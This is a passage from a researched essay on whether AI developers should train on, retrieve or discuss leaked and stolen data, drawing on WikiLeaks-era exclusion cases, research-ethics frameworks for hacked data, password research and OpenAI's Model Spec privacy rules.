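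That compromise would preserve much of a leak's value, but not all of it. Michael's count required the full text with all its markers, more than a news story would normally reproduce. A reader who suspects that a newspaper has misread a document also needs to see the original. So the argument gives a good reason to let AI systems use some leaked originals, but no reason to let them use the clinic's records, which are not evidence of anything the public needs to know.

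### Who decides what counts as theft

Under an exclusion rule, someone must decide which material is illicit, and the institutions that leaks embarrass have an interest in that decision. Garamone and Daniel (2010) reported in *Clinton* that Hillary Clinton, then Secretary of State, called the release of the leaked diplomatic cables an attack on the international community that put lives in danger. O'Loughlin cites officials who later said the leaks had done no obvious damage to key American interests.

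Officials also leak secrets when it suits them. O'Loughlin quotes Jack Goldsmith, a former assistant attorney general, who found it hard to reconcile the anger at WikiLeaks with senior officials' habit of revealing top secret information without authorisation. Governments also share documents they have taken from others. As Darnton notes, the US National Archives gives researchers more than 70,000 rolls of microfilmed records from Nazi Germany and other Axis powers, whose authors didn't consent.

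If developers excluded everything that an institution described as stolen, a government or company could keep evidence against itself out of the systems people use to ask about it. Private companies are easy to pressure. After the WikiLeaks releases, Senator Joe Lieberman pushed Amazon, MasterCard and PayPal to stop hosting the organisation's accounts or processing its payments. A politician could make a similar demand of an AI developer.

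This seems a decisive objection to any rule that excludes data just because it is stamped classified or its owner complains. But accepting everything that appears online gives power to the people who choose what to leak. Darnton cites a study suggesting that hackers supplied almost 70 per cent of the documents on WikiLeaks' site, and leakers or whistleblowers less than 10 per cent. The study also suggested that WikiLeaks had withheld documents about Donald Trump while releasing material about Clinton. Boustead and Herr add that Russian intelligence agencies broke into the systems of American political parties and used WikiLeaks to hide their part in the release. A system that treats such a collection as ordinary public data may repeat the hackers' selection without any sign that something is missing.

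The worry about censorship also depends on who asks for the exclusion. A patient who wants a developer to leave out her diagnosis isn't hiding anything the public has a right to know.

### Attackers have it anyway

The Homeland Security official who complained to Aftergood also objected that foreign officials would read the cables and assume their American counterparts had done the same. American officials who obeyed the rules would then go into meetings knowing less about their own government's leaked messages than the foreign officials did. The official expected this to do more damage than letting federal staff read the cables.

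Supporters of open use can say the same about the password dump. Criminals already have it, so excluding it from an AI system doesn't slow them down, but does stop the system from helping a customer choose a password that isn't on the list.

However, defenders can use a different system from the public. A security company can train a specialised tool on the dump and control who uses it, and a diplomat with the right clearance can read the cable. A public chatbot also serves people who want to misuse the data but lack the skill to find or work with it. Keeping the dump out of the chatbot but allowing it in the specialised tool would deny those people help without affecting the security company's work. The public would still lose something, since an ordinary customer would have to know that the specialised tool existed.

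### Three attempts at official ignorance

Several institutions did decide to ignore material that everyone else could see, and their experience gives some idea of what exclusion costs.

In December 2010 the White House's Office of Management and Budget sent federal agencies a model notice. The *Notice to Employees and Contractors Concerning Safeguarding of Classified Information* (2010) said that a leaked document stays classified until an authorised official declassifies it. It told employees and contractors not to open such documents on computers connected to unclassified government systems, because this could put classified material on those systems. They could still read news reports that discussed the documents.

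The policy had a sensible purpose. The journalist Barton Gellman later observed that a government that declassified everything that leaked would let leakers decide what was secret. But people soon thought the rules were broader than they were. O'Loughlin describes the directive as a ban on reading newspaper accounts, but the notice expressly allowed staff to read them. The Homeland Security official had heard that opening a cable, even on a personal computer, would be a security violation. The notice was less clear about this, because a separate clause barred staff from any classified material unless they had clearance and a need to know.

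People outside the government were also warned. Columbia University's school of international affairs advised students to avoid the WikiLeaks site and related news stories because reading them might hurt their chances of getting a government job. The State Department, supposedly the source of this advice, said it had no formal policy, and Columbia withdrew the guidance.

*International Studies Quarterly*, a leading international relations journal, went further. Michael reported on the political science site Good Authority that by 2014 the journal had a provisional policy against handling manuscripts that used leaked documents, if such use could count as mishandling classified material. The policy, adopted on legal advice, covered both direct quotation and data mining. The journal's editor told him that editors were "in an untenable position" and that the policy would stay until the International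 Studies Association, which owns the journal, took broader action. Reviewers were also a problem, because some academics hold security clearances and could get into trouble for reading a manuscript that quoted a cable.

Crikey's *Are US academics who cite WikiLeaks blackballed?* (2015) reported that the association's executive director denied it had any formal policy against publishing WikiLeaks material. It also reported that the journal had previously published work based on the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that leaked in 1971, decades before the government declassified them in 2011.

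It is hard to tell how much research the policy prevented. O'Loughlin knew of four papers that editors had returned without review because they used WikiLeaks material, though he doesn't name the journals. Darnton found 116 articles in 20 leading journals between 2010 and 2020 that cited leaked material directly, including seven in *International Studies Quarterly* itself. Those seven may not have broken the policy, since not every leaked document is classified.

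Other scholars may never have started working with the leaks. In a 2011 survey that Darnton cites, 10 per cent of American respondents said they had used WikiLeaks for research, compared with 42 per cent in France. Fear of the US government could explain the gap, but so could differences in what the two groups study. O'Loughlin admits he is speculating about the extent of self-censorship, because people rarely report it. As of mid-2016, he knew of no scholar or journalist who had been punished for publishing work based on the leaks. His own team published an analysis of the Afghan logs within a month of their release, and he later received eight grants from the US National Science Foundation.

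The third case was a lecture that Gellman gave at Purdue University in September 2015 about Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked documents from the National Security Agency. Purdue streamed it live and promised him a permanent link. Gellman describes what followed in The Century Foundation's *Scholarship, Security and Spillage on Campus*. During questions, a research engineer asked whether the documents on his slides were unclassified, and he replied that they were still classified. Someone reported this to the university's security officer. Purdue had government clearance to do secret research, and the terms of that clearance required it to remove or destroy any classified information it found on an unauthorised system. It wiped every copy of the video and slides from its servers, and Gellman heard that staff had also considered destroying the projector.

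The classified images took up perhaps five of the ninety minutes of Barton Gellman's keynote at Purdue, and millions of people had already seen them online. Gellman first counted three images, but The Century Foundation's *You Decide* corrects the number to seven. A Purdue spokeswoman told him that deleting the whole video had been an "overreaction". In Purdue University's *Purdue statement on Barton Gellman keynote speech* (2015), Gerry McCartney, who had organised the conference, still rejected the idea that obeying federal law restricted free inquiry, but he conceded that it might have been better to block only the classified information. In Princeton CITP's *Classified material in the public domain*, Gellman objected that a version without the images would lose some of his central points.

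Exclusion did not make the documents secret again in any of these cases. It hurt people who followed the rules, such as the officials who went into meetings less prepared and the authors whose papers were returned unread. Outsiders with good connections did better. O'Loughlin notes that the military gave similar data on Iraq to selected academics, while other scholars worried that using the leaked version would end their careers.

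AI developers have similar reasons to be overcautious. They have lawyers and, in some cases, government contracts, and wrongly excluding a document usually harms them less than wrongly including one. A crude filter could easily repeat Purdue's mistake by discarding a long, useful page because it quotes two lines of a leaked memo.

Exclusion from an AI system is milder in one respect, though, because it doesn't stop anyone from reading a cable elsewhere. Federal employees, by contrast, risked their jobs if they read the cables, and Gellman had no recording of his own. Exclusion does more harm if people come to rely on AI systems to find documents.

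### Institutions and private people

All three cases concern government secrets, so they are weak evidence about stolen records of private life. But government documents also describe private people. Embassies wrote down what dissidents and other informants told them in confidence, and marked some of their names "strictly protect". The Federation of American Scientists' *A Bad Name* (2010) reports that Rush Holt, a congressman who often criticised excessive secrecy, read some of the Afghan war logs and concluded that their release "could indeed cause real harm to real people". WikiLeaks had held back about 14,000 of the 91,000 entries to protect Afghans who had cooperated with foreign forces, but some names remained. O'Loughlin, citing the editor of *The New York Times*, says that early fears of attacks on those people proved misplaced.

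People who defend using leaks often handle them more carefully than they would ordinary public data. O'Loughlin's team didn't repost the war logs, even though other researchers needed them to check the results. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, withheld the volumes on peace talks with North Vietnam. Neither thought a document's availability or its importance to the public settled how to treat it.

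Two of the arguments for open use are that leaks can be the only record of important events and that exclusion helps institutions hide misconduct. Both depend on the power that governments and companies have over other people. They support letting AI systems use the law-firm files, although those files may also name clients who did nothing wrong. They don't justify using a patient's records or an intimate image, because the people exposed have no such power. The argument that the disclosure can't be undone does apply to private people, but they are also the people who can still be harmed when someone new reads the data or infers something new from it.

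The pirated novel doesn't fit the position well, because a developer who treated it like any other book in the shops would still need a licence or a legal exception to copy it.

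## The case for judging each use, drawn from research ethics

Universities often have to decide whether scholars may use data that somebody else obtained wrongly. A committee usually judges each proposed use rather than the whole dataset, considering what good could come of it and who could get hurt. It may therefore approve one project and refuse another that uses the same files. Supporters of the third position think AI developers should handle leaked and stolen material this way too.

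Much of the reasoning comes from medicine, where the original wrong was far worse than a hack.

### The Dachau data

Nazi scientists at the Dachau concentration camp held prisoners in tanks of icy water, or left them naked in freezing weather, to find out how much cold a person can survive and how to revive someone close to death. They used 300 to 400 prisoners and killed about 80. In *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?* (2021), the bioethicist Arthur Caplan recalls that the physiologist Robert Pozos asked him in 1988 about using the results. Pozos studied hypothermia in consenting volunteers, and he never let them get near the potentially fatal temperatures that only the Nazis had studied.

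Stephen Post wrote that using data from unethical experiments violates the victims anew, and he rejected any use of it as a "grave profanity under all circumstances". Jonathan Steinberg (2015) would allow its use only when necessary to preserve life. Boustead and Herr set out both views and describe a survey by Ross Halpin (2010) of physicians, medical scientists and bioethicists. A majority would use such data if the science was valid and the data was necessary to preserve life. The survey shows what the professions most likely to use the data would accept, but it did not include survivors.

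The American Medical Association (AMA) takes a similar view in its code of ethics. Physicians may use or publish findings from unethical experiments only if rigorous analysis has validated them, no comparable data exists, and people would certainly die without the knowledge. They must also disclose where the data came from, acknowledge that the experiments were unethical, give compelling reasons for using the data, and pay respect to the victims.

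The Dachau data may not pass that test. Some critics think measurements on sick and starving prisoners have little scientific value, and Farahani and Janhonen (2024), in *Indignity of Nazi data*, point out that nobody can ethically repeat the experiments to check the results. Other ethicists would apply a less strict test than the AMA. *The ‘Ethical’ COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives*, which discusses research on cells from aborted foetuses, argues that when the benefits are valuable enough, using unethical past research is acceptable and even required.

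Caplan found that armed forces in many countries had already used the Dachau findings, beginning soon after the war. He thinks the argument over whether to use tainted findings has distracted people from how such findings quietly become part of medical knowledge while their origin is forgotten. He recommends honest teaching and careful citation. Pozos, by contrast, decided in 1992 that scientists should have access to the data but should not cite it, according to Farahani and Janhonen, and he kept it out of his own work.

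Training a language model produces, by default, the result Caplan objects to. A scientist who relies on the Dachau figures can acknowledge their origin in a footnote, but if a model is trained on the clinic's stolen records, usually neither the developer nor the user could tell which answers draw on them.

The analogy with hacked data is limited, though. The Dachau scientists harmed people to produce their data, whereas the clinic's records came from ordinary medical care and the wrong was in taking and publishing them. The clinic's patients are also alive, so a new use can expose them again. Rules for hacked data therefore need stricter privacy terms than the AMA's code, but they can probably allow uses with benefits smaller than saving a life.

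### How researchers justify using stolen data

Computer scientists started using stolen data long before they agreed on any rules for it. Thomas and colleagues examined 28 papers on subjects such as malware, password dumps, hacked forums, classified documents and the Panama Papers, a leak from a law firm that set up offshore companies. They identified five reasons researchers gave for using the data, and considered some of them weak.

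The weakest argument was that other researchers had already published work based on the same dataset. Thomas and colleagues answer that published work isn't always ethical, and that doing something different with the data needs its own justification. An AI developer who points out that competitors already train on a dataset makes the same poor argument.

They also reject the claim that anything is ethical once the data is public, because researchers can apply new techniques to old files, for instance to identify anonymous people in them. They are more open to the claim that a project does no additional harm, but say that the research should not identify anyone and that the researchers may need to store the data securely. The claim fails for images of child abuse if every viewing counts as further abuse. A developer could store the data securely, but it would not meet the condition about identification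 if its model can name a patient in the data.

The two remaining reasons are better. One is that criminals already use the data, so defenders need it too. Thomas and colleagues accept this if the research prevents or reduces harm without creating more. The other is that the research would be impossible without the data, which they think might be a good justification if the work brings enough benefit and no additional harm. Both reasons depend on what the researcher is trying to do, so they are hard to apply to a general-purpose model.

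The survey also sorts safeguards into three kinds. Researchers can store the data securely, with encryption and limited access. They can protect privacy by not trying to identify anyone and not revealing identities. They can also control sharing, for example by releasing only anonymised parts under a legal agreement, or by running other people's code on the data instead of giving them the files. Protecting privacy was among the most common safeguards, perhaps because it takes little effort. Only four papers discussed controlled sharing.

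Formal oversight was rare. Of the 28 papers, 12 had a section on ethics. Two reported approval from an ethics board (a committee that reviews research before it starts), two said they were exempt, and 24 did not mention a board. In both approved studies, the researchers had sought approval because they were also running surveys or other research with people, so the approvals had little to do with stolen data. One of the exemptions rested partly on the claim that the data contained nothing that could identify a person, although it probably included email addresses.

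Thomas and colleagues chose papers partly because they discussed ethics, so ordinary practice may well have been worse than these figures suggest, but a paper that doesn't mention a board may still have gone through one. The survey also dates from 2017, when Thomas and colleagues thought standards were improving. Still, the survey gives a good reason not to let people who want a dataset decide alone whether they may have it. The researchers surveyed described the benefits of their work more readily than the harms, and teams using the same data justified it in quite different ways.

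### Rules for a committee

The main American guide to ethics in computing research is the Menlo Report, which the Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. David Dittrich, who argued that stolen private data remains private, co-wrote it. The report takes three principles from older rules for medical and behavioural research. Respect for persons usually means getting their consent, beneficence means doing as much good and as little harm as possible, and justice means spreading the risks and benefits fairly. It adds a fourth, respect for law and the public interest, which includes being open about what the researchers did.

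These principles don't settle what to do with a stolen database, and two bioethicists in Switzerland have tried to be more specific. Ienca and Vayena (2021), in *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?*, argue that such research needs a justification even where it is lawful. EPFL's *Can responsible research be done with hacked data?* summarises their starting point as a presumption that the research is unethical, mainly because it violates the consent and privacy of the people in the data. A project can overcome the presumption by meeting six requirements, which The Register's *Is it OK to use stolen data?* (2021) reports in roughly these terms:

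1. *Uniqueness.* The researchers can show that they could not have collected the data by conventional methods.
2. *Benefit.* The research has high social value, and its benefits clearly outweigh the possible harms.
3. *Consent.* Identifiable people have given explicit and informed consent. If that is impossible, the project should go ahead only if the risk is minimal and the benefits are obvious.
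4. *Traceability.* The researchers keep a record of how and where they obtained the data.
5. *Privacy.* They state when they have used identifiable data without consent, and explain how they have protected the people in it.
6. *Approval.* An ethics board reviews the project.

Ienca was stricter on some of these points in an ETH News interview, *We have to ask ourselves what to do with hacked data*. He said scientists must anonymise the data even if the hackers have already published the names, and a project must not put anyone at greater risk than the hack already has. He also wants scientists to be open about their sources so that others don't feel driven to steal data. He would make approval compulsory because he doesn't think individual researchers should judge whether they have met the other requirements.

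Boustead and Herr work through similar questions: whether consent is possible, whether the benefits justify the harms, whether the research selects its subjects fairly and protects vulnerable people, whether it is transparent, and which laws the leak violated. They also consider how the data got out. Leakers may have released only part of it or altered some of it, so Boustead and Herr suggest comparing different copies of supposedly the same document. They warn that asking for consent can itself distress people who didn't know their data had leaked.

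The question of fairness in research ethics applies directly to AI. People who can't opt out of having their data collected, or who use services with poor security, are more likely to appear in a leak. If a developer trains a model on whatever has leaked, those people bear the risk that it will memorise something about them, while everyone shares the benefits.

### Two opposite decisions

Two research teams have published detailed accounts of how they decided whether to use a hacked dataset, and they reached opposite conclusions.

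*The Ethics of Using Hacked Data* (Poor and Davidson, 2016) describes a dilemma the two researchers faced while studying crowdfunding. They wanted data on every project on Patreon and had planned to collect it with a scraper, a program that saves web pages automatically, but they found no way to be sure of reaching all the projects. The company did not answer their email. In October 2015, a hack put all the data online, about 15 gigabytes. "This was such a gift!" they write, but they disagreed about whether to use it. One thought the data was now public, like a newspaper archive, while the other thought that using it would breach several ethical standards.

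They asked other internet researchers on a mailing list about using the data. Most who replied had reservations, a few said they wouldn't use it, and nobody would use it without reservations. The pair listed three arguments for using the data and six against. The arguments for were that the data was public, that their work might serve the public good, and that they couldn't get exactly this data any other way. The first two arguments against were that they couldn't reliably separate public from private information in the files, and that they might see private messages while cleaning the data. Using it might also legitimise crime, and it would go against users' expectations and be done without their consent. Finally, they didn't need the data, since they could gather all or most of it in a more lawful and accepted way. They decided not to use it.

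That last argument is debatable, because whether a dataset is unique depends partly on how good an answer the researcher insists on. The hacked files were complete, while scraping would have given Poor and Davidson a sample they couldn't fully trust. They were willing to accept a worse answer, but a more ambitious team could have described the same files as irreplaceable.

Waldek and colleagues judged that they could justify using their data. They wanted to identify online behaviour that might show a far-right extremist moving towards violence. Their first source was Iron March, a neo-fascist discussion board whose database of more than 1,500 accounts appeared online in 2019. Its users had written as though no outsider was watching. The second was Gab, a lightly moderated social network where a man announced his intention to attack before he murdered eleven people at a Pittsburgh synagogue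 in 2018. Hackers later took more than 40 million Gab posts, some of them private. A group called Distributed Denial of Secrets holds that data and gives it only to journalists and researchers whose identity it has verified.

The team applied Ienca and Vayena's requirements to the project and made a strong case for uniqueness. Few violent extremists are available to interview, some are in prison, and approaching them can be dangerous. Extremist sites often vanish without warning, and Gab blocks scrapers. The team also argued that stolen data would not disappear halfway through the project, though this sounds more like a convenience than a necessity.

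Their university's ethics committee in Australia waived consent. In return, the team promised to replace usernames with codes before the analysis, to look for patterns rather than study individuals, and to avoid quoting posts or to redact or paraphrase them. They also limited their time reading the material, to protect themselves. They admit some risk remains. The original files are still online, so somebody could match an anonymised record to its source, and other people have already published details that identify some users.

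The two decisions are consistent because one team had a tolerable alternative and the other didn't, and Waldek and colleagues cite the Patreon case to explain what uniqueness means. But sympathy may also have played a part. Patreon's users were mostly artists and their supporters, while the extremists were people few committee members would want to protect. Waldek and colleagues openly favour liberal democracy, and think the extremists would be unlikely to consent to research that might harm their cause. A committee could too easily apply that reasoning to any group it disliked.

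Poor and Davidson end with the harder problem that researchers nearly always believe their work will benefit the public, so somebody else has to decide whether it will. The committee in the second case made that decision, and its chair advised the team before they applied. This kind of review takes time, even for two datasets.

### Stolen passwords

Password research is the best case for using stolen data. A dump of stolen passwords shows what people choose when a real account is at stake, whereas people in a survey may describe their habits inaccurately or choose more carefully than usual. Researchers have used dumps to learn how often people reuse a password on several sites and which rules lead to stronger passwords. The findings help companies protect their customers, including people whose passwords were stolen, and attackers study the same lists whether or not researchers do.

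Good practice is also fairly well established. Thomas and colleagues describe one group that treated its lists as confidential, even though anyone could find them online, and shared them only with legitimate researchers who agreed to follow ethical standards. The security researcher Mark Burnett was less cautious. Poor and Davidson report that in 2015 he published 10 million usernames and passwords, after removing the names of the sites they came from, and argued that this could not plausibly do further harm because all of the data was already available. However, his release also saved potential attackers the work of collecting the data.

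Two websites offered the public information from leaked databases in very different ways. Have I Been Pwned lets people find out whether their details have leaked and warns them if it happens again. According to Thomas and colleagues, it never hands out passwords, and it checks that someone controls an email address before revealing personal information linked to it. LeakedSource sold anyone access to passwords, some scrambled and some already cracked. The site shut down, and police arrested its operators.

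Both sites relied on the same kind of stolen data. Excluding all such data would have ruled out the useful service along with the harmful one, and treating it as ordinary public information would give no reason to object to either. This is the strongest argument for judging each use separately.

Models that guess passwords are harder to judge. Thomas and colleagues describe OMEN, a guessing program that outperformed the best existing tools when its developers tested it on leaked databases from MySpace, Facebook and the gaming company RockYou. Later researchers built neural networks, such as PassGAN (2017) and the language model PassGPT (2023), that learned from leaked passwords how to generate plausible new ones. A company can use such a model to reject easily guessed passwords, but a criminal can use it to break into accounts. A committee could reasonably approve the research but ask the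 team to delete email addresses before training and to release only a tool that scores a password's strength.

Even in password research, stolen data isn't always the only option. Poor and Davidson mention that researchers found a safer way to share password statistics and persuaded Yahoo to release password frequencies for 70 million users. Those frequencies are enough to study how many people choose the same password, but a model can't learn how people construct passwords without the passwords themselves.

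### A general-purpose training run

Suppose the developer of a general-purpose chatbot asked an ethics board for permission to keep the clinic's records in its pretraining data. The board could apply Ienca and Vayena's requirements in order.

The developer would first have to show that it needs the records and can't get anything equivalent by proper means. If the records contain 10 million tokens and the training data contains 10 trillion, they make up one millionth of it. The most direct test would be to train the model once with the records and once without, and compare the results. This would be extremely expensive, and the two models would probably be equally good at medicine, which would show that the developer didn't need the records. The developer might have a stronger case if it argued for all leaked documents together, since a whole category could make a measurable difference. But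 the board would then be approving patient files and law-firm documents in a single decision, when this approach was meant to judge them separately.

The developer would also have a weak case on benefits. The board has to weigh what the clinic's records add to the model, which is almost nothing, because nearly everything the model might do, from tutoring children to helping scientists, would still be possible without them. The chance that the model will memorise a particular patient's diagnosis may also be small, but the patient gets very little in return for the risk, and strangers will be able to question the model for as long as it is in use.

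Boards also weigh risks against a stated aim, and a general-purpose model has no such aim. Waldek and colleagues could say what they were looking for and promise not to look for anything else. A chatbot's developer can't make that promise on behalf of millions of users, who may include both nurses and blackmailers.

Getting consent is also impractical, since the developer may not know whose records it has. The board could waive consent only if the risk was minimal and the benefits obvious, and the developer has shown no obvious benefit.

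Keeping a record of sources is more achievable. A developer can log the address of every page it collects and the date it collected it. For a famous leak, that may be enough to trace the history of the data. For a patient file reposted without explanation, the log would show where the crawler found it but not how it left the clinic.

The developer could in principle protect privacy by removing names and other identifying details before training, so that the model couldn't memorise a link between a patient and a diagnosis. But the developer would first have to find the records among billions of pages, and once it had found them it could and should leave them out, since it doesn't need them. The other safeguards are also poorly suited to AI models, because giving the public access to a model is close to the opposite of controlled sharing.

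There may also be no review board to ask. Boustead and Herr note that the American rules on research with human subjects apply only to federally funded institutions, which leaves out many private companies. A company could set up its own board, but its members might share their employer's interest in approving the work. Thomas and colleagues complain that some university boards still lack the expertise to assess computing research. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) describes six mock AI and data science proposals, developed with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, for learning about the ethical problems such projects raise.

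Speed would remain a problem even for a capable board. Cambridge's board aims to answer simple cases within five working days, which is quick for a single study but far too slow for a crawler. Farahani and Janhonen's proposal for data from unethical medical experiments might help. They want an institute under UNESCO to keep a central registry of such data, with a board that includes representatives of the victims and decides who may use the data. A similar registry of well-known leaks would let one decision guide many developers. It could cover the Ashley Madison database, but it would miss an intimate picture that a former partner has just posted.

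A general-purpose training run therefore fails the requirements on uniqueness, benefit and consent, can only partly meet those on traceability and privacy, and has no obvious body to approve it. Ienca and Vayena presume that using hacked data is wrong, so by their standard the developer should leave the clinic's records out. Supporters of exclusion want the same outcome, but this argument for it is less demanding, because the developer must justify an exception and nobody has to prove that training violates the patients again.

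Supporters of open use will reply that this argument depends entirely on the presumption against use, and for some material they have a point. Ienca and Vayena base that presumption on consent and privacy, which matter much less for a manufacturer's price list or a government's draft treaty. Thomas and colleagues note that ethics reviews generally consider harm to people and the environment, not to companies.

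The requirements are also awkward to apply to the law-firm files. Those documents may be the only evidence of what the officials did, and the public benefit could be large. Thomas and colleagues report that Europol used the Panama Papers to identify 3,500 criminals among the firm's clients. But Ienca would have scientists remove the names, which are what the public most needs to know in this case. Anonymised files would still help an economist who studies tax havens, but not a citizen who wants to know whether a minister has hidden money abroad. Research ethics developed to protect the people whom researchers study, so it offers little guidance when the purpose is to hold those people to account.

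### Models with a single purpose

A narrow model does better on most of the requirements. Suppose a security company trains a model on the password dump only to warn customers about weak passwords. The company can state its aim, explain why invented passwords wouldn't work as well, and identify the dump it is using. It can't realistically ask every customer of the shopping site for consent, but it can reduce the risk by deleting email addresses, keeping the model on its own servers and showing users only a score. An outside board could review all of this in one sitting. The company would still need to check that the model doesn't reveal rare passwords.

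Having a single purpose isn't enough to make a use acceptable, however. Boustead and Herr give the example of an algorithm trained on leaked messages to identify LGBTQ people from their writing. Its purpose is as narrow as the password model's, but it should raise serious ethical concerns. The same is true of Stuart Schechter's hypothetical program for predicting mental illness from stolen medical records.

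Other narrow projects can't justify using illicit data because their developers have alternatives, as Poor and Davidson did. A team building a diagnostic model can ask hospitals for records under proper agreements, so it doesn't need the clinic's stolen files. A company developing software to detect intimate images shared without consent could work with victims who choose to submit theirs. Developers can buy the bestselling novel, although permission to train on it may cost more than a copy.

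Retrieval suits this approach better than pretraining because each search begins with a question, which gives some indication of its purpose. A public chatbot still can't tell who is asking or why. It would be much easier to justify a search tool limited to the law-firm files and open only to journalists and researchers whose identities had been checked. Distributed Denial of Secrets already restricts access to the Gab data this way, without any AI.

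## The case for letting systems know it but limiting what they say

Suppose a nurse comes across a neighbour's diagnosis in the clinic's stolen records on the forum. She can't forget it, but if she keeps it to herself, most people would think she has done her neighbour little wrong. Supporters of the fourth position want similar restraint from AI systems. They think the serious wrong is telling the information to someone who has no right to it, so developers should control what their systems say about people and leave most of what the models have learned in place.

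### Knowing and disclosing

Many jobs require people to know things they don't disclose. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a customer-service agent who studies a training manual and uses it to answer customers' questions but doesn't show it to them. The example is about the confidential instructions that businesses give OpenAI's models, but the comparison could also apply to leaked data.

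The comparison fits leaked data less well. The agent's employer chose to hand over the manual, but nobody with the right to share the patients' files gave them to the developer. Supporters therefore have to argue that even wrongly obtained knowledge does little harm if nobody passes it on. If they are right, controlling outputs has some practical advantages over exclusion.

A developer that wants to exclude a clinic's leaked records from training must find them among billions of pages, often with nothing to show where they came from. To control outputs, it only has to recognise questions about a named person's health. Excluding the records prevents the model only from memorising a diagnosis, while an output control can also withhold one that the model inferred from other text or found by web search.

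Output rules are also easier to change. If newspapers report what the law-firm files contain, the developer can let its chatbot discuss them without training a new model. And users can see a refusal, so they know there may be something to look for elsewhere. If the model had never learned about a scandal, they might conclude that nothing happened.

Developers get models to refuse requests partly by fine-tuning them. OpenAI (2025) describes training its models to reject requests for private or sensitive personal information even when that information exists online. Such training makes a refusal the most likely reply to a question about a named patient's diagnosis. But it doesn't necessarily remove the link between the patient and the diagnosis from the model, and people have sometimes extracted memorised data from models.

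In addition to refusals, OpenAI tries to leave out websites known for illegal content and sites that mainly collect personal information, and it masks personal details before training. It therefore combines the fourth position with some exclusion.

### OpenAI's rules

The *Model Spec* is a useful example because it includes sample requests along with the rules. The details below come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026, but the summaries in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to the privacy rules.

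The central rule is that a model must decline requests for private or sensitive details about a person, even details anyone could find online. OpenAI gives the rule its highest level of authority, so neither users nor the businesses that build products on its models can switch it off. OpenAI classes sensitive personal data as "restricted content", along with detailed instructions for making weapons. A model may not supply such content even for research or historical purposes. The only exception is material the user has already provided.

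Whether information counts as private depends partly on context. For public figures, a model should be able to give information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm if disclosed. OpenAI uses the example of someone in Toronto who asks for the mayor's phone number and email address. The model should give the office details but decline if the user then asks for the mayor's personal mobile number.

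In another example, a user who wants a business partnership asks for a list of everyone at a company called Acme, with their emails, home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and credit card details. The model should decline to share the private details and suggest a better way to make contact. OpenAI comments that the right answer leaves out social security and card numbers "even if they've leaked online".

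OpenAI also gives an example of a bad answer to the same request, in which the model collects names from LinkedIn, guesses each person's email address, sends test messages to see which ones bounce, and looks up home addresses on a property map. None of those steps needs leaked data, but OpenAI rejects the answer because the employees would still lose their privacy.

A refusal can reveal information. If a chatbot declined to discuss one woman's health but replied that it had no information about her sister, a user could guess which of them was in the clinic's records. OpenAI recognises a similar problem with confidential instructions. It tells models to neither confirm nor deny what those instructions contain, and notes that even refusing some carefully worded questions may reveal something. A developer can largely avoid the problem by having the model refuse all medical questions about private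 individuals, whether or not it has an answer.

All of this describes what OpenAI wants its models to do, and they don't always do it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec usually describes behaviour up to about three months ahead of current models. Training also can't cover every situation, and a model may learn to give the right answers in training in a way that doesn't work in other situations.

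### The five test cases

A model that follows the rules refuses to give a named patient's diagnosis, even if the clinic's records are on an open web page. It can still explain which symptoms tend to occur together, even if it learned some of that from the stolen files. Supporters of the fourth position want this result.

A similar distinction applies to the password dump. The model shouldn't reveal the password for a particular email address, but it can tell a customer that a pet's name followed by a year is easy to guess.

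For the law-firm files, what the model should say depends on whom the user asks about and what the press has already reported. If a minister's offshore company has been widely covered, that information is generally public and the model can discuss it. A bank balance that appears only in the leaked files is a harder case, because the model would be the one making it widely known. A private client of the firm who did nothing wrong gets the same protection as the clinic's patients.

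The rules are less complete on intimate images. By default, OpenAI's models should not produce erotica or depictions of non-consensual sexual activity outside settings such as news or science. In a comment on its plans for adult content, OpenAI says it will also draw "a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. But the exception for material that users provide covers sexual content too, apart from anything involving minors. OpenAI gives examples of that exception such as translating and summarising text, but doesn't explain what should happen when someone uploads a naked picture of a former partner and asks for a sharper version. A developer serious about the fourth position would need to write a rule for such requests.

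The pirated novel comes under a separate rule on creators' rights. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the full lyrics of a song still in copyright, and the model should decline and offer to analyse the themes instead. By the same reasoning, it could discuss the novel's plot but not recite a chapter. This protects the author from a chatbot that gives away the book, but it doesn't address any copy the developer may have taken from a pirate site, since the chatbot would give the same answers if the developer had paid for a licence.

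### When users upload stolen files

OpenAI's rules for uploaded material are much more permissive. A model should comply with limited requests to transform or analyse content the user has directly provided, even if it couldn't have supplied that content itself. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads an alumni directory and the model turns it into the spreadsheet they asked for, with each person's name, class year and phone number. The model should assume the user has the right to provide the file, because OpenAI's terms of use forbid using its services to violate other people's rights.

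Suppose a reporter and a blackmailer both upload the law firm's stolen files and, without explaining why, ask for a table of clients, their phone numbers and the sums they hid. Under these rules, both get the table. OpenAI also forbids the model from asking users about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse.

OpenAI tells its models to refuse when a user reveals an illicit aim, even if they would have given the same information in another context, because helping would implicitly endorse the crime. A model must therefore refuse if the blackmailer says he wants to know whom to threaten, but the rule does not stop blackmailers who hide their purpose.

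The exception covers only content that the user includes directly, so the reporter has to have the files already. If she pastes a link to the forum and asks the model to fetch the patient records or the clients' phone numbers, the model should decline.

OpenAI argues that someone who already has the content gains little from having a model transform it, particularly when ordinary software could do the same job. It also points to legitimate uses, such as sorting abusive posts for a moderation team. The argument is convincing for translation or spell-checking, but less so for analysis. A blackmailer with 100,000 patient files may have no practical way to read them all, and a model would do the hardest part of his work if it picked out the wealthy patients with embarrassing diagnoses.

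One useful limit in the rules is that the model should output only material from the user's own input, without adding new restricted content. This seems to rule out answering a request to guess which patients have an undiagnosed mental illness, which was Stuart Schechter's worry about research on stolen medical records.

OpenAI relies on other parts of its service to handle some of the remaining risk. These can block particular requests, watch for unusual activity and respond to reports of unauthorised content. That seems sensible, because a model has only one conversation to work from, which often doesn't show how the user obtained a file. But reports won't catch every case, because a patient may not know that someone has uploaded her records.

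### Anthropic's approach

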